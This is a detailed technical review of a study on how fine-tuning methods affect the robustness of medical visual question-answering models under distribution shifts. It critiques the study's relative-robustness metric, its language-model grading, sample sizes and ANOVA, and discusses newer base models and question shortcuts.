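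This also makes RR hard to compare between open-ended questions and closed-ended ones, whose scale starts at 0. On the closed-ended questions of the same split, the same model falls from 0.76 to 0.08, an RR of 0.10. Judged by RR, it seems four times as robust on open-ended questions. With the floor removed, its performance collapses on both types, and it retains 13% of its score on open-ended questions and 10% on closed-ended ones.

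The distortion is milder on SLAKE, where the scores are higher. With (IA)³, the open-ended score falls from 4.36 to 3.46 when the images change to X-rays, which is an RR of 0.79, or 0.73 measured from the floor. Dividing star ratings also treats the steps between them as equal and four stars as exactly twice as good as two, but the grading instructions define the stars only in words, from "Incorrect" to "Perfect Match".

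### Why word matching fails and how Gemma grades

All these measures require a person or a program to mark the answers. The older automatic methods count the words, or short runs of words, that an answer shares with the expected one. F1, for example, combines the fraction of the model's words that appear in the expected answer with the fraction of the expected words that appear in the model's answer.

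If the expected answer is "no fracture in the left tibia" and the model writes "fracture in the left tibia", it gets an F1 of 0.91 for the opposite diagnosis, because all five of its words match and it misses only one of the six expected. If the expected answer is "radiograph" and the model writes "X-ray", its F1 is 0. Kahl and colleagues found the first kind of error in OVQA, where a wrong answer can share "left", "fracture" or the name of a bone with the expected answer.

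They therefore used Gemma to grade the answers. The program gives full marks to any answer that exactly matches the expected one, without calling Gemma. Otherwise, it sends Gemma the question, the expected answer, the model's answer and written criteria, and Gemma returns a score. Gemma doesn't receive the image, so it can check whether the two answers agree but not whether the expected answer is correct.

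Kahl and colleagues wrote separate grading criteria for open-ended questions, ordinary closed-ended questions and the two-option questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA. On the two-option questions, Gemma gives half a mark for a partly right answer, such as "both" when only one finding is present, so "accuracy" on this dataset can overstate the share of right answers. Guessing at random among the four possible answers (either finding, both or none) earns an average of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.5, although only a quarter of the guesses are right.

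### The human rater study

To check the grading, Kahl and colleagues drew 100 open-ended questions at random from each dataset, leaving out exact matches. Five people, whom they do not describe as clinicians, scored the answers. The researchers then compared these scores with those of several language models and word-matching methods.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. It takes every possible pair of answers (4,950 pairs for 100 answers) and checks whether both graders prefer the same one. Without ties,

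τ = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the graders put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Star ratings produce many ties, so Kahl and colleagues used a version that corrects for them.

Gemma's agreement with the human scores was higher than that of the best word-matching method, by 0.15 on SLAKE and 0.21 on OVQA. Ignoring ties, a gap of 0.21 means that Gemma put about ten more pairs in every hundred in the human order. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, Gemma's agreement was 0.03 to 0.08 lower than that of the word-matching methods, although it was higher than on the other two datasets. The open-ended answers in MIMIC-CXR-VQA are comma-separated lists of findings from a fixed vocabulary, and counting shared words works well on such lists.

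On SLAKE and OVQA, Gemma's scores agreed with the average human score better than the raters agreed with one another. This comparison favors Gemma, because averaging five people's scores removes much of their individual disagreement. BioMistral, a medical language model, and Prometheus, a model built for grading, were among the worst graders despite their specialized training.

Kahl and colleagues chose Gemma because it did best on these 300 answers, so its agreement on new answers is probably a little lower. They also report agreement for each whole dataset, without separating in-distribution answers from shifted ones, and RR is reliable only if the grader is equally strict on both. If a model is right 80% of the time on each set, but the grader recognises 95% of the right answers on the in-distribution set and only 80% on the shifted one, the measured scores are 0.76 and 0.64. RR is then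 0.84, even though the model's accuracy didn't drop.

Such a difference in strictness is plausible. Fine-tuning teaches a model the usual wording of a dataset's answers, but on unfamiliar questions the model may give a correct answer in different words.

### Newer evidence on language models as graders

The choice of grader can change how robust a model appears. Dong and colleagues (October 2026) scored the same open-ended answers by exact match and with a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which checked whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. By exact match, their own model, trained from Qwen3-VL, scored 40.0% in domain and 25.5% out of domain, an out-of-domain to in-domain ratio of 0.64. With the language model as grader, it scored 42.7% and 31.9%, a ratio of 0.75.

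MediX-R1, another medical VLM in their comparison, scored 11.7% in domain and 3.3% out of domain by exact match, a ratio of 0.28. When the language model graded the same answers, the scores were 24.9% and 23.2%, a ratio of 0.93. "In domain" refers here to the datasets that Dong and colleagues trained on, so these ratios don't measure MediX-R1's robustness to a shift from its own training data. They do show how strongly the measured drop can depend on the grader.

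Two physicians then checked 200 pairs of answers without seeing the language model's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 179 pairs, and the language model matched them on 168 of these, or 93.9%. The sample deliberately included 60 difficult pairs with nearly the same meaning. The physicians agreed on 46 of those, and the language model matched them on 36, or 78.3%. In ten of its 11 errors, the language model rejected an answer that both physicians accepted. A grader with this bias would understate a model's score most where the model's wording differs most from the expected answer, which is the problem described above for shifted data.

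Other recent work also suggests that these graders are more reliable on some tasks than others. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each marked 200 answers to open-ended exam questions. Their agreement with the language model was 0.649 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing a one-word answer with a one-word reference is closer to fact extraction than to marking an exam, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for SLAKE. The longer answers in OVQA may be harder to grade.

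Using a larger or newer model as the grader only partly solves the problem. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested leading commercial models as graders of clinical reasoning. On some tasks, the best model agreed with physicians as closely as physicians agreed with each other, but no unmodified model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, compared with 28% to 30% for Claude and GPT-5.

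Agreement between two language-model graders is weak evidence that their grades are correct, because both could make the same mistakes. In *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical image questions, Llama 3.3 and a GPT-4 model agreed with a kappa of 0.943. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used a more demanding check, in which experts labelled 125 answers, including all 55 on which the graders had disagreed. For a study of robustness, the most useful check would be expert labels for answers on both the original and the shifted data.

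### Small test sets

Even with a perfect grader, sampling error would remain, and it matters most for the 56 organ-size questions in SLAKE. Kahl and colleagues do not say how many of these are closed-ended, but 17 is a fairly safe inference from the scores. The models they ran only once scored 0.71, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.47 on the closed-ended part, which correspond to 12, 6, 7 and 8 right answers out of 17. The open-ended scores, such as 171/39 = 4.38, are consistent with the other 39 questions being open-ended if Gemma always gave whole stars.

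The fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med got 0.35, or 6 out of 17. A 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The model answered 6 of 17 questions correctly on the shifted data, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson) of 0.17 to 0.59 for its accuracy. Its in-distribution accuracy was 0.56, measured on a much larger test set. If we treat that figure as exact, the ratio of shifted to in-distribution accuracy (RR), published as 0.63, could be anything from 0.31 to 1.05. The data are therefore compatible with the model losing about two thirds of its accuracy or none of it. One more correct answer would raise RR by 0.1.

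Repeating the PEFT runs with different random seeds adds less evidence than it seems to, because every run uses the same questions. (IA)³ averaged 0.53 on this part, or 9 of 17 questions, three more than full fine-tuning. If the two methods differed only on those three questions, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25, far from significant.

Kahl and colleagues also compared the methods statistically. They resampled each test set to obtain 100 RR values per experiment, then applied Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the test treated the 100 values as independent measurements, it made the results look too certain. The spread of the resampled values already estimates the standard error, and the t-test divides it again by √100 = 10. Resampling more often would then make almost any difference significant, even with no new patients.

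Large test sets can also mislead when many questions share an image. Sinhal and colleagues had a similar problem in their second collection, where thousands of tissue images were cut from only 25 slides. They corrected for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. The age split of MIMIC-CXR-VQA has about 28 questions per radiograph, so its design effect would be 3.7 even if ρ were only 0.1. The 2,076 shifted cases would then carry about as much information as 560 independent questions, and the confidence intervals would be nearly twice as wide as those calculated by treating every question as independent.

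## How the methods compare across datasets and shifts

Kahl and colleagues applied the four fine-tuning methods to both base models on all seven splits. For each combination of model and split, they ran each PEFT method three times with different random seeds and full fine-tuning once, producing 140 fine-tuned models in total. The tables below give the results for the medical base model, LLaVA-Med 1.5. Each cell contains the in-distribution score, the out-of-distribution score and, in brackets, the relative robustness (RR).

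Closed-ended accuracy, from 0 to 1:

| Withheld group | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE: X-rays | 0.57 → 0.48 (0.84) | 0.85 → 0.62 (0.73) | 0.88 → 0.45 (0.51) | 0.85 → 0.64 (0.75) |
| SLAKE: organ size | 0.56 → 0.35 (0.63) | 0.85 → 0.49 (0.57) | 0.87 → 0.39 (0.45) | 0.87 → 0.53 (0.61) |
| OVQA: leg | 0.72 → 0.58 (0.80) | 0.86 → 0.75 (0.87) | 0.86 → 0.77 (0.90) | 0.84 → 0.75 (0.90) |
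| OVQA: organ system | 0.76 → 0.08 (0.10) | 0.82 → 0.86 (1.05) | 0.84 → 0.74 (0.88) | 0.80 → 0.72 (0.90) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: women | 0.75 → 0.75 (1.00) | 0.52 → 0.54 (1.04) | 0.75 → 0.76 (1.02) | 0.61 → 0.63 (1.04) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: other ethnicities | 0.73 → 0.78 (1.07) | 0.54 → 0.64 (1.19) | 0.71 → 0.79 (1.12) | 0.61 → 0.70 (1.15) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: under 40 | 0.71 → 0.79 (1.10) | 0.51 → 0.66 (1.37) | 0.73 → 0.78 (1.07) | 0.58 → 0.74 (1.30) |

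Open-ended scores, from one to five stars:

| Withheld group | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE: X-rays | 4.09 → 3.25 (0.79) | 4.27 → 3.63 (0.85) | 4.36 → 3.59 (0.82) | 4.36 → 3.46 (0.79) |
| SLAKE: organ size | 4.14 → 4.38 (1.06) | 4.23 → 4.34 (1.03) | 4.29 → 4.15 (0.97) | 4.27 → 4.15 (0.97) |
| OVQA: leg | 3.16 → 2.19 (0.69) | 3.18 → 2.44 (0.77) | 3.27 → 2.49 (0.76) | 3.26 → 2.48 (0.76) |
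| OVQA: organ system | 2.98 → 1.25 (0.42) | 2.93 → 1.98 (0.67) | 3.09 → 1.98 (0.64) | 3.00 → 1.77 (0.59) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: women | 3.41 → 3.43 (1.01) | 3.25 → 3.30 (1.01) | 3.35 → 3.41 (1.02) | 3.33 → 3.36 (1.01) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: other ethnicities | 3.26 → 3.54 (1.09) | 3.14 → 3.37 (1.07) | 3.32 → 3.58 (1.08) | 3.25 → 3.52 (1.08) |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA: under 40 | 3.27 → 3.51 (1.07) | 3.19 → 3.35 (1.05) | 3.36 → 3.54 (1.05) | 3.20 → 3.41 (1.06) |

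The MIMIC-CXR-VQA figures for prompt tuning and LoRA come from an earlier version of the paper. The (IA)³ scores on that dataset changed by up to six percentage points between versions, so small differences there mean little. The published RR is the average of each seed's ratio, so it can differ from the ratio of the two averages in a cell.

LoRA is the best PEFT method in distribution, averaging 80.6% on closed-ended questions and 3.6 stars on open-ended ones. Kahl and colleagues describe its lead as quite small, and on SLAKE and OVQA every other PEFT method is within four points of it on closed-ended questions. But on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, LoRA leads (IA)³ by 10 to 15 points and prompt tuning by 17 to 23.

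The lead disappears when the data shift. Averaged over the seven splits, closed-ended accuracy on the withheld groups is 67% for both LoRA and (IA)³, 65% for prompt tuning and 54% for full fine-tuning.

### SLAKE

On SLAKE's closed-ended questions, the RR averages 0.48 for LoRA, 0.65 for prompt tuning and 0.68 for (IA)³. LoRA has the highest accuracy before the shift but loses the most under it. Most of the evidence for this comes from the X-ray split, which has a large shifted test set. On that set, LoRA's accuracy is 0.45, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for the other two PEFT methods, and the standard deviations between seeds are only 0.03 to 0.07.

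The organ-size split has only about 17 closed-ended questions, so it adds little to the comparison. LoRA averages between six and seven correct answers, and (IA)³ averages nine. LLaVA-Med without fine-tuning got 12 right, so training on the other question types may have damaged an ability the model already had, but the split is too small to establish this.

The results differ for open-ended questions, where the models keep 79% to 85% of their score on X-rays and 97% to 106% on organ size. Part of the contrast with closed-ended questions is an artefact of the star scale, which starts at 1 and so makes drops look smaller. But when we measure from the bottom of the scale, LoRA still keeps 77% of its score on X-rays, compared with 51% on closed-ended questions.

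Kahl and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between questions. A withheld question may resemble those in the fine-tuning set closely enough for the model to apply what it learned. Kahl and colleagues didn't measure this resemblance, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

### OVQA

The three PEFT methods perform almost identically when the withheld images show legs. Their closed-ended accuracy falls from 0.84–0.86 to 0.75–0.77, and their open-ended scores after the shift differ by only 0.05 stars. This split has 5,350 shifted test cases and very little variation between seeds, so it is good evidence that the similarity is real.

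The gain from fine-tuning is also small on the open-ended leg questions. LLaVA-Med scores 2.27 stars without fine-tuning and 2.44 to 2.49 with a PEFT method. Full fine-tuning lowers the score to 2.19.

The largest failure in the comparison occurs when the withheld questions are about organ systems. The fully fine-tuned model's closed-ended accuracy falls from 0.76 to 0.08. Every closed-ended question kept from OVQA has two options, so guessing would give about 0.5, and a score of 0.08 must have a systematic cause. The model either gives answers that match neither option or picks the wrong option nearly every time, but Kahl and colleagues don't report which. The fully fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6 also scores 0.08, so a single unlucky run is an unlikely explanation, though an unsuitable learning rate could have lowered both scores.

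The PEFT methods do far better on the same closed-ended questions, and prompt tuning even improves, from 0.82 to 0.86. All of them do badly on the open-ended organ-system questions, where their scores fall from about three stars to between 1.77 and 1.98. LLaVA-Med without any fine-tuning scores 2.32 on these questions, so a hospital would be better off using it than a version fine-tuned on OVQA.

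On OVQA, the models are more robust on closed-ended questions than on open-ended ones, the reverse of SLAKE. The average RR of the PEFT methods on OVQA's organ-system split is 0.94 for closed-ended questions and 0.63 for open-ended ones. On SLAKE's organ-size split, it is 0.54 for closed-ended questions and about 0.98 for open-ended ones. Both splits withhold a type of question, so knowing the kind of shift barely helps predict whether closed-ended or open-ended answers will suffer more.

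### MIMIC-CXR-VQA

With the medical base model, RR is at or above 1 for every method on all three patient splits. Taken at face value, this means that models trained on men do as well on women, and models trained on patients over 60 do better on patients under 40. Kahl and colleagues conclude that the models are generally robust to population shifts, but add that low performance may explain this apparent robustness.

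Their doubt is justified for two of the methods. The PEFT methods average only 61% on closed-ended questions in distribution, which Kahl and colleagues consider insufficient for practical use. Prompt tuning scores 0.51 to 0.54, about the same as random guessing. A model that has learned almost nothing from the radiographs has little accuracy to lose when the patients change. Results also vary widely between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.15, so some runs probably failed to learn the task.

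LoRA and full fine-tuning are harder to dismiss because they score between 0.71 and 0.75. Full fine-tuning matches LoRA here and beats the other PEFT methods, an exception to Kahl and colleagues' general statement that it doesn't outperform PEFT. One possible reason is the larger fine-tuning set, with about 150,000 cases compared with 3,448 in SLAKE's X-ray split.

Even for these stronger models, an RR above 1 does not show that the shift is harmless. RR compares one model on two groups of patients, and if the shifted group's questions are easier, the resulting gain could hide a loss caused by the shift. Radiographs of younger patients probably show fewer abnormalities, which would make many questions easier for a model that can recognise a normal chest. The mix of correct answers also seems to change, since a LoRA model trained without images falls from 0.59 to 0.35 on the age split.

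To measure how much withholding a patient group from training lowers a model's score on that group, researchers would need a second model trained on an equally large set that includes the group. Full fine-tuning without young patients scored 0.79 on them. If a model trained partly on young patients scored 0.85, leaving them out would have lowered the score by six points, even with an RR of 1.10. Kahl and colleagues did not train this second kind of model.

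An average score can also hide a complete failure on a few questions. A model trained only on men could get every question about the patient's gender wrong for women, and its overall score would fall by only about three points, which a small improvement on other questions would offset.

These models are not always robust to a change in patient age, even within one hospital. With full fine-tuning, the general-purpose base model, LLaVA 1.6, falls from 0.53 to 0.33 on closed-ended questions under this shift, an RR of 0.62. With prompt tuning it falls from 0.63 to 0.51, although the result varies widely between seeds. With (IA)³ it rises from 0.65 to 0.71.

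### The same shifts with a general-purpose base model

Which method looks fragile also depends on the base model. The next table gives closed-ended accuracy on the withheld groups for LLaVA 1.6, with RR in brackets.

| Withheld group | No fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE: X-rays | 0.75 | 0.48 (0.91) | 0.58 (0.72) | 0.68 (0.77) | 0.57 (0.66) |
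| SLAKE: organ size | 0.41 | 0.47 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.78) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.57 (0.65) |
| OVQA: leg | 0.46 | 0.74 (0.91) | 0.72 (0.87) | 0.74 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.90) |
| OVQA: organ system | 0.70 | 0.08 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.31 (0.39) | 0.75 (0.93) |

LoRA was the weakest PEFT method on SLAKE when the base model was LLaVA-Med. With LLaVA 1.6 it was the strongest there but did poorly on OVQA's organ-system questions, where its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.31. That is also below the guessing rate, so the LoRA model seems to share some of the fully fine-tuned model's systematic error. A developer who had tested LoRA only on LLaVA-Med would have expected it to struggle with X-rays but not with organ systems.

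On the organ-system questions, LoRA raises LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 0.38 to 0.74 but lowers LLaVA 1.6's from 0.70 to 0.31. The data and method are the same in both cases, but the base models differ in their initial ability, which LoRA can evidently either improve or reduce.

LLaVA 1.6 without fine-tuning scores 0.75 on the closed-ended X-ray questions, higher than any of the fine-tuned models built from either base. This may reflect a tendency to give the same answer rather than an ability to read X-rays. LLaVA-Med without fine-tuning scores 0.31 on the same questions, so the two scores add up to close to 1, which could happen if one model tends to answer "yes", the other tends to answer "no", and most of the correct answers are the same. Separate accuracies for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show whether this is the explanation.

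### Whether "no winner" means "no difference"

Kahl and colleagues conclude that no fine-tuning method is consistently more robust than the others. They compared the resampled RR values for every pair of methods on every shift using Welch's t-test, with a correction for multiple testing, and counted how often each method significantly beat each of the others. Full fine-tuning tended to win less often and lose more often, while the three PEFT methods had similar records.

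No method is consistently the most robust. With the medical base, (IA)³ has an RR at least as high as LoRA's on all seven closed-ended splits, but with LLaVA 1.6, LoRA has the higher RR on both SLAKE splits. On open-ended X-ray questions with the medical base, prompt tuning has the highest RR.

The lack of a consistent winner does not show that the methods are equally robust. To show equivalence, researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as five percentage points, and show that the true difference lies within it. Kahl and colleagues did not run such a test, and seven splits are too few to estimate the difference precisely. With the medical base, LoRA's closed-ended accuracy on the withheld groups averages 0.4 percentage points lower than (IA)³'s. Treating the seven splits as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 11 points lower to 10 points higher. The splits share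 datasets, so the real uncertainty is greater.

A t-test on resampled values can overstate certainty, which would tend to produce too many winners, so a weak test does not explain the lack of a winner within a single shift. The PEFT methods therefore probably have similar records because their wins and losses cancel across shifts, rather than because they repeatedly tie.

Differences between methods can matter to a practitioner even when they cancel out across datasets and shifts. On the organ-system questions, LLaVA 1.6's accuracy ranges from 0.08 to 0.75 depending on the method. Kahl and colleagues say that robustness alone is not a decisive factor in choosing a method. A more exact reading of their data is that nobody can yet predict which method will be robust to a given shift, so a hospital should test several on the shift it expects. The leg images are the only case where the evidence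 suggests that the choice among PEFT methods makes no practical difference.

### Variation between shifts and between methods

The second main conclusion is that robustness depends more on the shift than on the method. Kahl and colleagues tested it with a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA). They grouped the RR values by shift and compared the variation between groups with the variation inside them, which comes from the different methods:

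F = [Σ_g n(r̄_g − r̄)²/(k − 1)] / [Σ_g Σ_m (r_gm − r̄_g)²/(N − k)].

Here r_gm is the RR of method m in group g, r̄_g is the average RR in that group, and r̄ is the average of all N values. Each of the k groups has n methods. If the shift made no difference, F would be around 1.

| Dataset | F, all methods | p | F, without full fine-tuning | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 19.16 | 0.00007 | 16.83 | 0.0008 |
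| OVQA | 1.11 | 0.38 | 21.71 | 0.0003 |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 5.92 | 0.002 | 5.84 | 0.006 |

On OVQA, the comparison depends heavily on whether full fine-tuning is included. With it, RR values on closed-ended organ-system questions range from 0.10 to 1.05, and the variation within this group masks the other differences. Without it, they range from 0.88 to 1.05, and F rises from 1.11 to 21.71. Excluding full fine-tuning is reasonable if it was badly tuned. But if its collapse is a real property of the method, then the choice of method matters about as much as the shift on OVQA.

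There is a further difficulty with how the groups were formed. SLAKE has two shifts, but its F value comes from four groups, because closed-ended and open-ended questions count separately for each shift. The RR values in the tables above confirm this. The four group averages are 0.71 and 0.81 for X-rays (closed and open) and 0.57 and 1.01 for organ size, and they give

F = 0.1388/0.00724 = 19.2,

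which matches the published figure. The same grouping reproduces both OVQA values. "Variation between shifts" therefore includes the difference between closed-ended and open-ended questions, whose scores are on different scales.

When we separate the two question types, the shift still clearly matters more than the method for open-ended questions, with F values of 53 on SLAKE and 30 on OVQA. The evidence is weaker for closed-ended questions. Comparing the two shifts on those questions alone lowers F to 3.1 (p ≈ 0.13) on SLAKE and, without full fine-tuning, to about 1.0 on OVQA.

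The conclusion holds again if we pool the datasets. An ANOVA on the closed-ended results of the three PEFT methods across all seven splits gives an F of about 22. Average RR is 0.54 to 0.66 on SLAKE, 0.89 to 0.94 on OVQA and 1.03 to 1.25 on MIMIC-CXR-VQA. But this comparison mixes the effect of the shift with every other difference between the datasets, including how easy the withheld group is and how well the models did to begin with. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA in particular, the ANOVA mostly reflects how far each RR lies above 1, which doesn't measure differences in how much harm a shift does.

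Robustness varies a great deal from one test to another, usually more than it varies among PEFT methods on the same test. Showing that the type of shift causes this variation would require several examples of each type.

### Withholding a different group, and changing image and question together

Kahl and colleagues tested a second example of each of two shift types on SLAKE. For one, they fine-tuned on CT and X-ray images and tested on MRI, instead of fine-tuning on CT and MRI and testing on X-rays. For the other, they withheld questions about position instead of size. They call these shifts "swapped", although neither simply exchanges the training and test groups.

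The models lost more on closed-ended questions in the original splits but more on open-ended questions in the new ones. Kahl and colleagues again point to related questions in the fine-tuning data as an explanation. A model fine-tuned on "Is this a study of the [body region]?" has learned much of what it needs to answer "Do the organs in the image exist in the [body region]?", even though that is one of the withheld position questions.

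They take the reversal as support for their claim that the shift matters more than the method. The reversal is also evidence against using the type of shift as a guide. X-rays and MRI are both withheld imaging types, and size and position are both withheld question types, yet the results differ in which questions suffer. A label such as "acquisition shift" describes what changed, but not how closely the new cases resemble the model's training data. A model fine-tuned on CT and tested on MRI slices has at least been trained on cross-sections of the body, while one fine-tuned on CT and MRI and tested on chest X-rays was given no images of that kind in fine-tuning.

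Based on these results, Kahl and colleagues recommend diversifying the training data to better reflect the patients and questions seen in practice, rather than only optimising the fine-tuning method. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because they changed which group was missing and did not test whether adding varied data improves robustness when the total amount is held constant.

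In a separate experiment on OVQA, Kahl and colleagues changed the image and the question at once. They tested only LLaVA-Med fine-tuned with (IA)³, withholding cases that pair a leg image with a question about organ systems and treating all other cases as in distribution. Robustness was lower than for either the leg split or the organ-system split. They expected this, reasoning that changing both inputs is a more extreme shift.

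By their definition, though, the fine-tuning set still contains leg images with other questions, and organ-system questions about hands, chests and heads, so only the combination is new. In that respect the test is milder than the single shifts, which remove all leg images or all organ-system questions. The low score may mean that the model learned to link organ-system answers to particular body parts and could not apply the question to a leg. The experiment used only one method and one base model, so it can't show whether LoRA or prompt tuning would handle new combinations better.

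### Medical and general-purpose base models

Kahl and colleagues also compared LLaVA-Med and LLaVA 1.6 as base models and concluded that neither is clearly better after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned both and compared Gemma's scores for the two models' answers to each question. The scores tied on 64% to 90% of answers. In the rest, LLaVA-Med scored higher slightly more often on SLAKE, OVQA and the open-ended questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA, but scored lower slightly more often on the closed-ended questions in MIMIC-CXR-VQA.

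Ties are weaker evidence of similarity than these percentages suggest. On a yes-or-no question, two models tie whenever both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will tie on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of questions by chance. A tie rate near the bottom of the reported range could therefore come from two models with quite different strengths.

The win counts also combine all four fine-tuning methods, so large differences in opposite directions cancel out. With LoRA, the general-purpose base is 23 points better on closed-ended X-ray questions, and the medical base is 43 points better on organ-system questions. On MIMIC-CXR-VQA, full fine-tuning works much better from the medical base (0.71 to 0.75 in distribution, compared with 0.50 to 0.59), while (IA)³ works better from the general-purpose one (0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 to 0.61).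 Neither base is best overall, but for a given method and task, the choice of base can matter more than the choice of PEFT method.

A difference between these two bases can't be credited to medical training alone either, since only LLaVA 1.6's training also updated the image encoder.

An earlier study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), compared medical models with the exact general-purpose models they were built from, so that medical training was the only difference. It tested seven pairs of text-only language models and two pairs of VLMs: the original LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with Open-Flamingo. The study did not fine-tune any of the models further, and it gave them either no examples or three examples in the prompt.

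Jeong and colleagues searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples for each model separately, because a format that suits one model may handicap another. They resampled the test questions 10,000 times, calculated the difference in accuracy between each medical model and its general-purpose original each time, and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Neither medical VLM consistently beat its original. Among the text-only models given three examples, the medical versions won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

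Each tie in the 49.8% is a statistical tie over a whole dataset, so that figure is not comparable to the 64% to 90% of individual answers on which LLaVA-Med and LLaVA 1.6 tied. Still, in both comparisons, medical training gave this generation of models no dependable advantage on medical question answering, with or without fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues also found that using one fixed prompt for every model, without significance tests, made medical training look more beneficial than it was. Both medical VLMs in their study date from 2023, and the study does not measure robustness to a shift, so it is mainly useful as background to the fine-tuning results.

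### Newer base models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the four-method comparison on a newer base model such as MedGemma 1.5 or Qwen-VL. Recent studies usually fine-tune such models with only one method. *MedProb* (2026) used full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, with one random seed and SLAKE as one of three datasets. *MedSIGHT* (2026) fine-tuned several recent medical models with LoRA at rank 32 and compared them on the same three datasets. These designs are useful for comparing models or training data, but they cannot show whether LoRA's unpredictable failures persist on newer models.

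The closest comparisons of methods are in segmentation, where a model outlines a structure in an image. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and visual prompt tuning on MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, using near and far out-of-distribution test sets. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning methods on MedSAM and a similar model, SAM-Med2D, using artificially damaged images. It also tested MedGemma 1.5 on VQA, but without fine-tuning.

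Cui and colleagues concluded that robustness depends mainly on the fine-tuning method and that LoRA is the least robust, which seems to contradict the SURE-VQA results. The overlap between predicted and correct outlines fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Most of that gap comes from SAM-Med2D. Under general corruptions such as blur and noise, SAM-Med2D's overlap fell by 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM's fell by 0.025 and 0.021. On three of the five datasets, MedSAM lost less with LoRA. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for all their segmentation runs, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

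The choice of image encoder may matter as much as the fine-tuning method. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of medical VQA presented at ICML, reports that changing only the encoder altered the drop in performance by up to 25% across SLAKE and two other datasets. Repeating the study on MedGemma 1.5 or Qwen-VL would change the language model and pre-training data along with the encoder, so separating their effects would require more than one new base model.

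## Why fine-tuned models fail: question shortcuts and weak image features

A fine-tuned model may fail on shifted data because it relied too much on the questions, because its image encoder missed the relevant detail, or because the rest of the model processed the encoder's output poorly. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, but testing the model without images shows how much of its score could have come from the text.

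### How a model learns to answer from the question

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a pattern that works on its training data but bypasses the intended task. In VQA, the usual shortcut is to give the most common answer to a question without using the image. If 95% of the training images paired with "Are there any fractures?" show a fracture, a model can always answer "yes" and be right for 95% of them.

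The training objective makes this likely. The lowest average loss a model can reach from the question Q alone is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A. If the model also uses the image V, the loss can fall further, but by no more than

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

For the fracture question, H(A | Q) is only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Once the model has learned to answer "yes", little loss remains to train it to detect fractures. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem, because the same answers are common there too.

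Researchers working on general visual question answering (VQA) have known about question shortcuts for years. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two early responses. Goyal and colleagues (2017) paired the same question with similar images that had different answers. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark whose common answers differ between the training and test sets, so that a model relying on answer frequencies would lose accuracy.

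A shortcut can also depend on exact wording. In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-Med on reworded medical questions and found that recall fell 40% compared with the original benchmarks. They attribute this partly to training data that favour syntactic patterns over meaning, and partly to a weak grasp of medical concepts.

### Two baselines that ignore the image

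Kahl and colleagues used two baselines to measure how well the questions alone predict the answers. The most-frequent-answer baseline is a lookup table. For a question q, it returns

â(q) = argmaxₐ N(q, a),

where N(q, a) is the number of times answer a follows that question in the training set. It needs questions that recur word for word, so they could not calculate it for MIMIC-CXR-VQA or for the shifted test sets. The no-image baseline is the same VLM, fine-tuned and tested without images. It can also exploit similarities between differently worded questions.

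The table gives closed-ended accuracy before any shift, with LLaVA-Med as the base model. The last two columns are averages over the three PEFT methods.

| Dataset | Distinct share of training questions | Most-frequent-answer baseline | No-image baseline | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.12 | 69.3% | 59.5% | 86.2% |
| OVQA | 0.07 | 73.6% | 72% | 83.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | 0.46 | not available | about 56% | 61% |

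On OVQA, a lookup table gets almost three quarters of the closed-ended questions right. LLaVA-Med, fully fine-tuned with images, does about as well, scoring 0.72 and 0.76 on the two splits.

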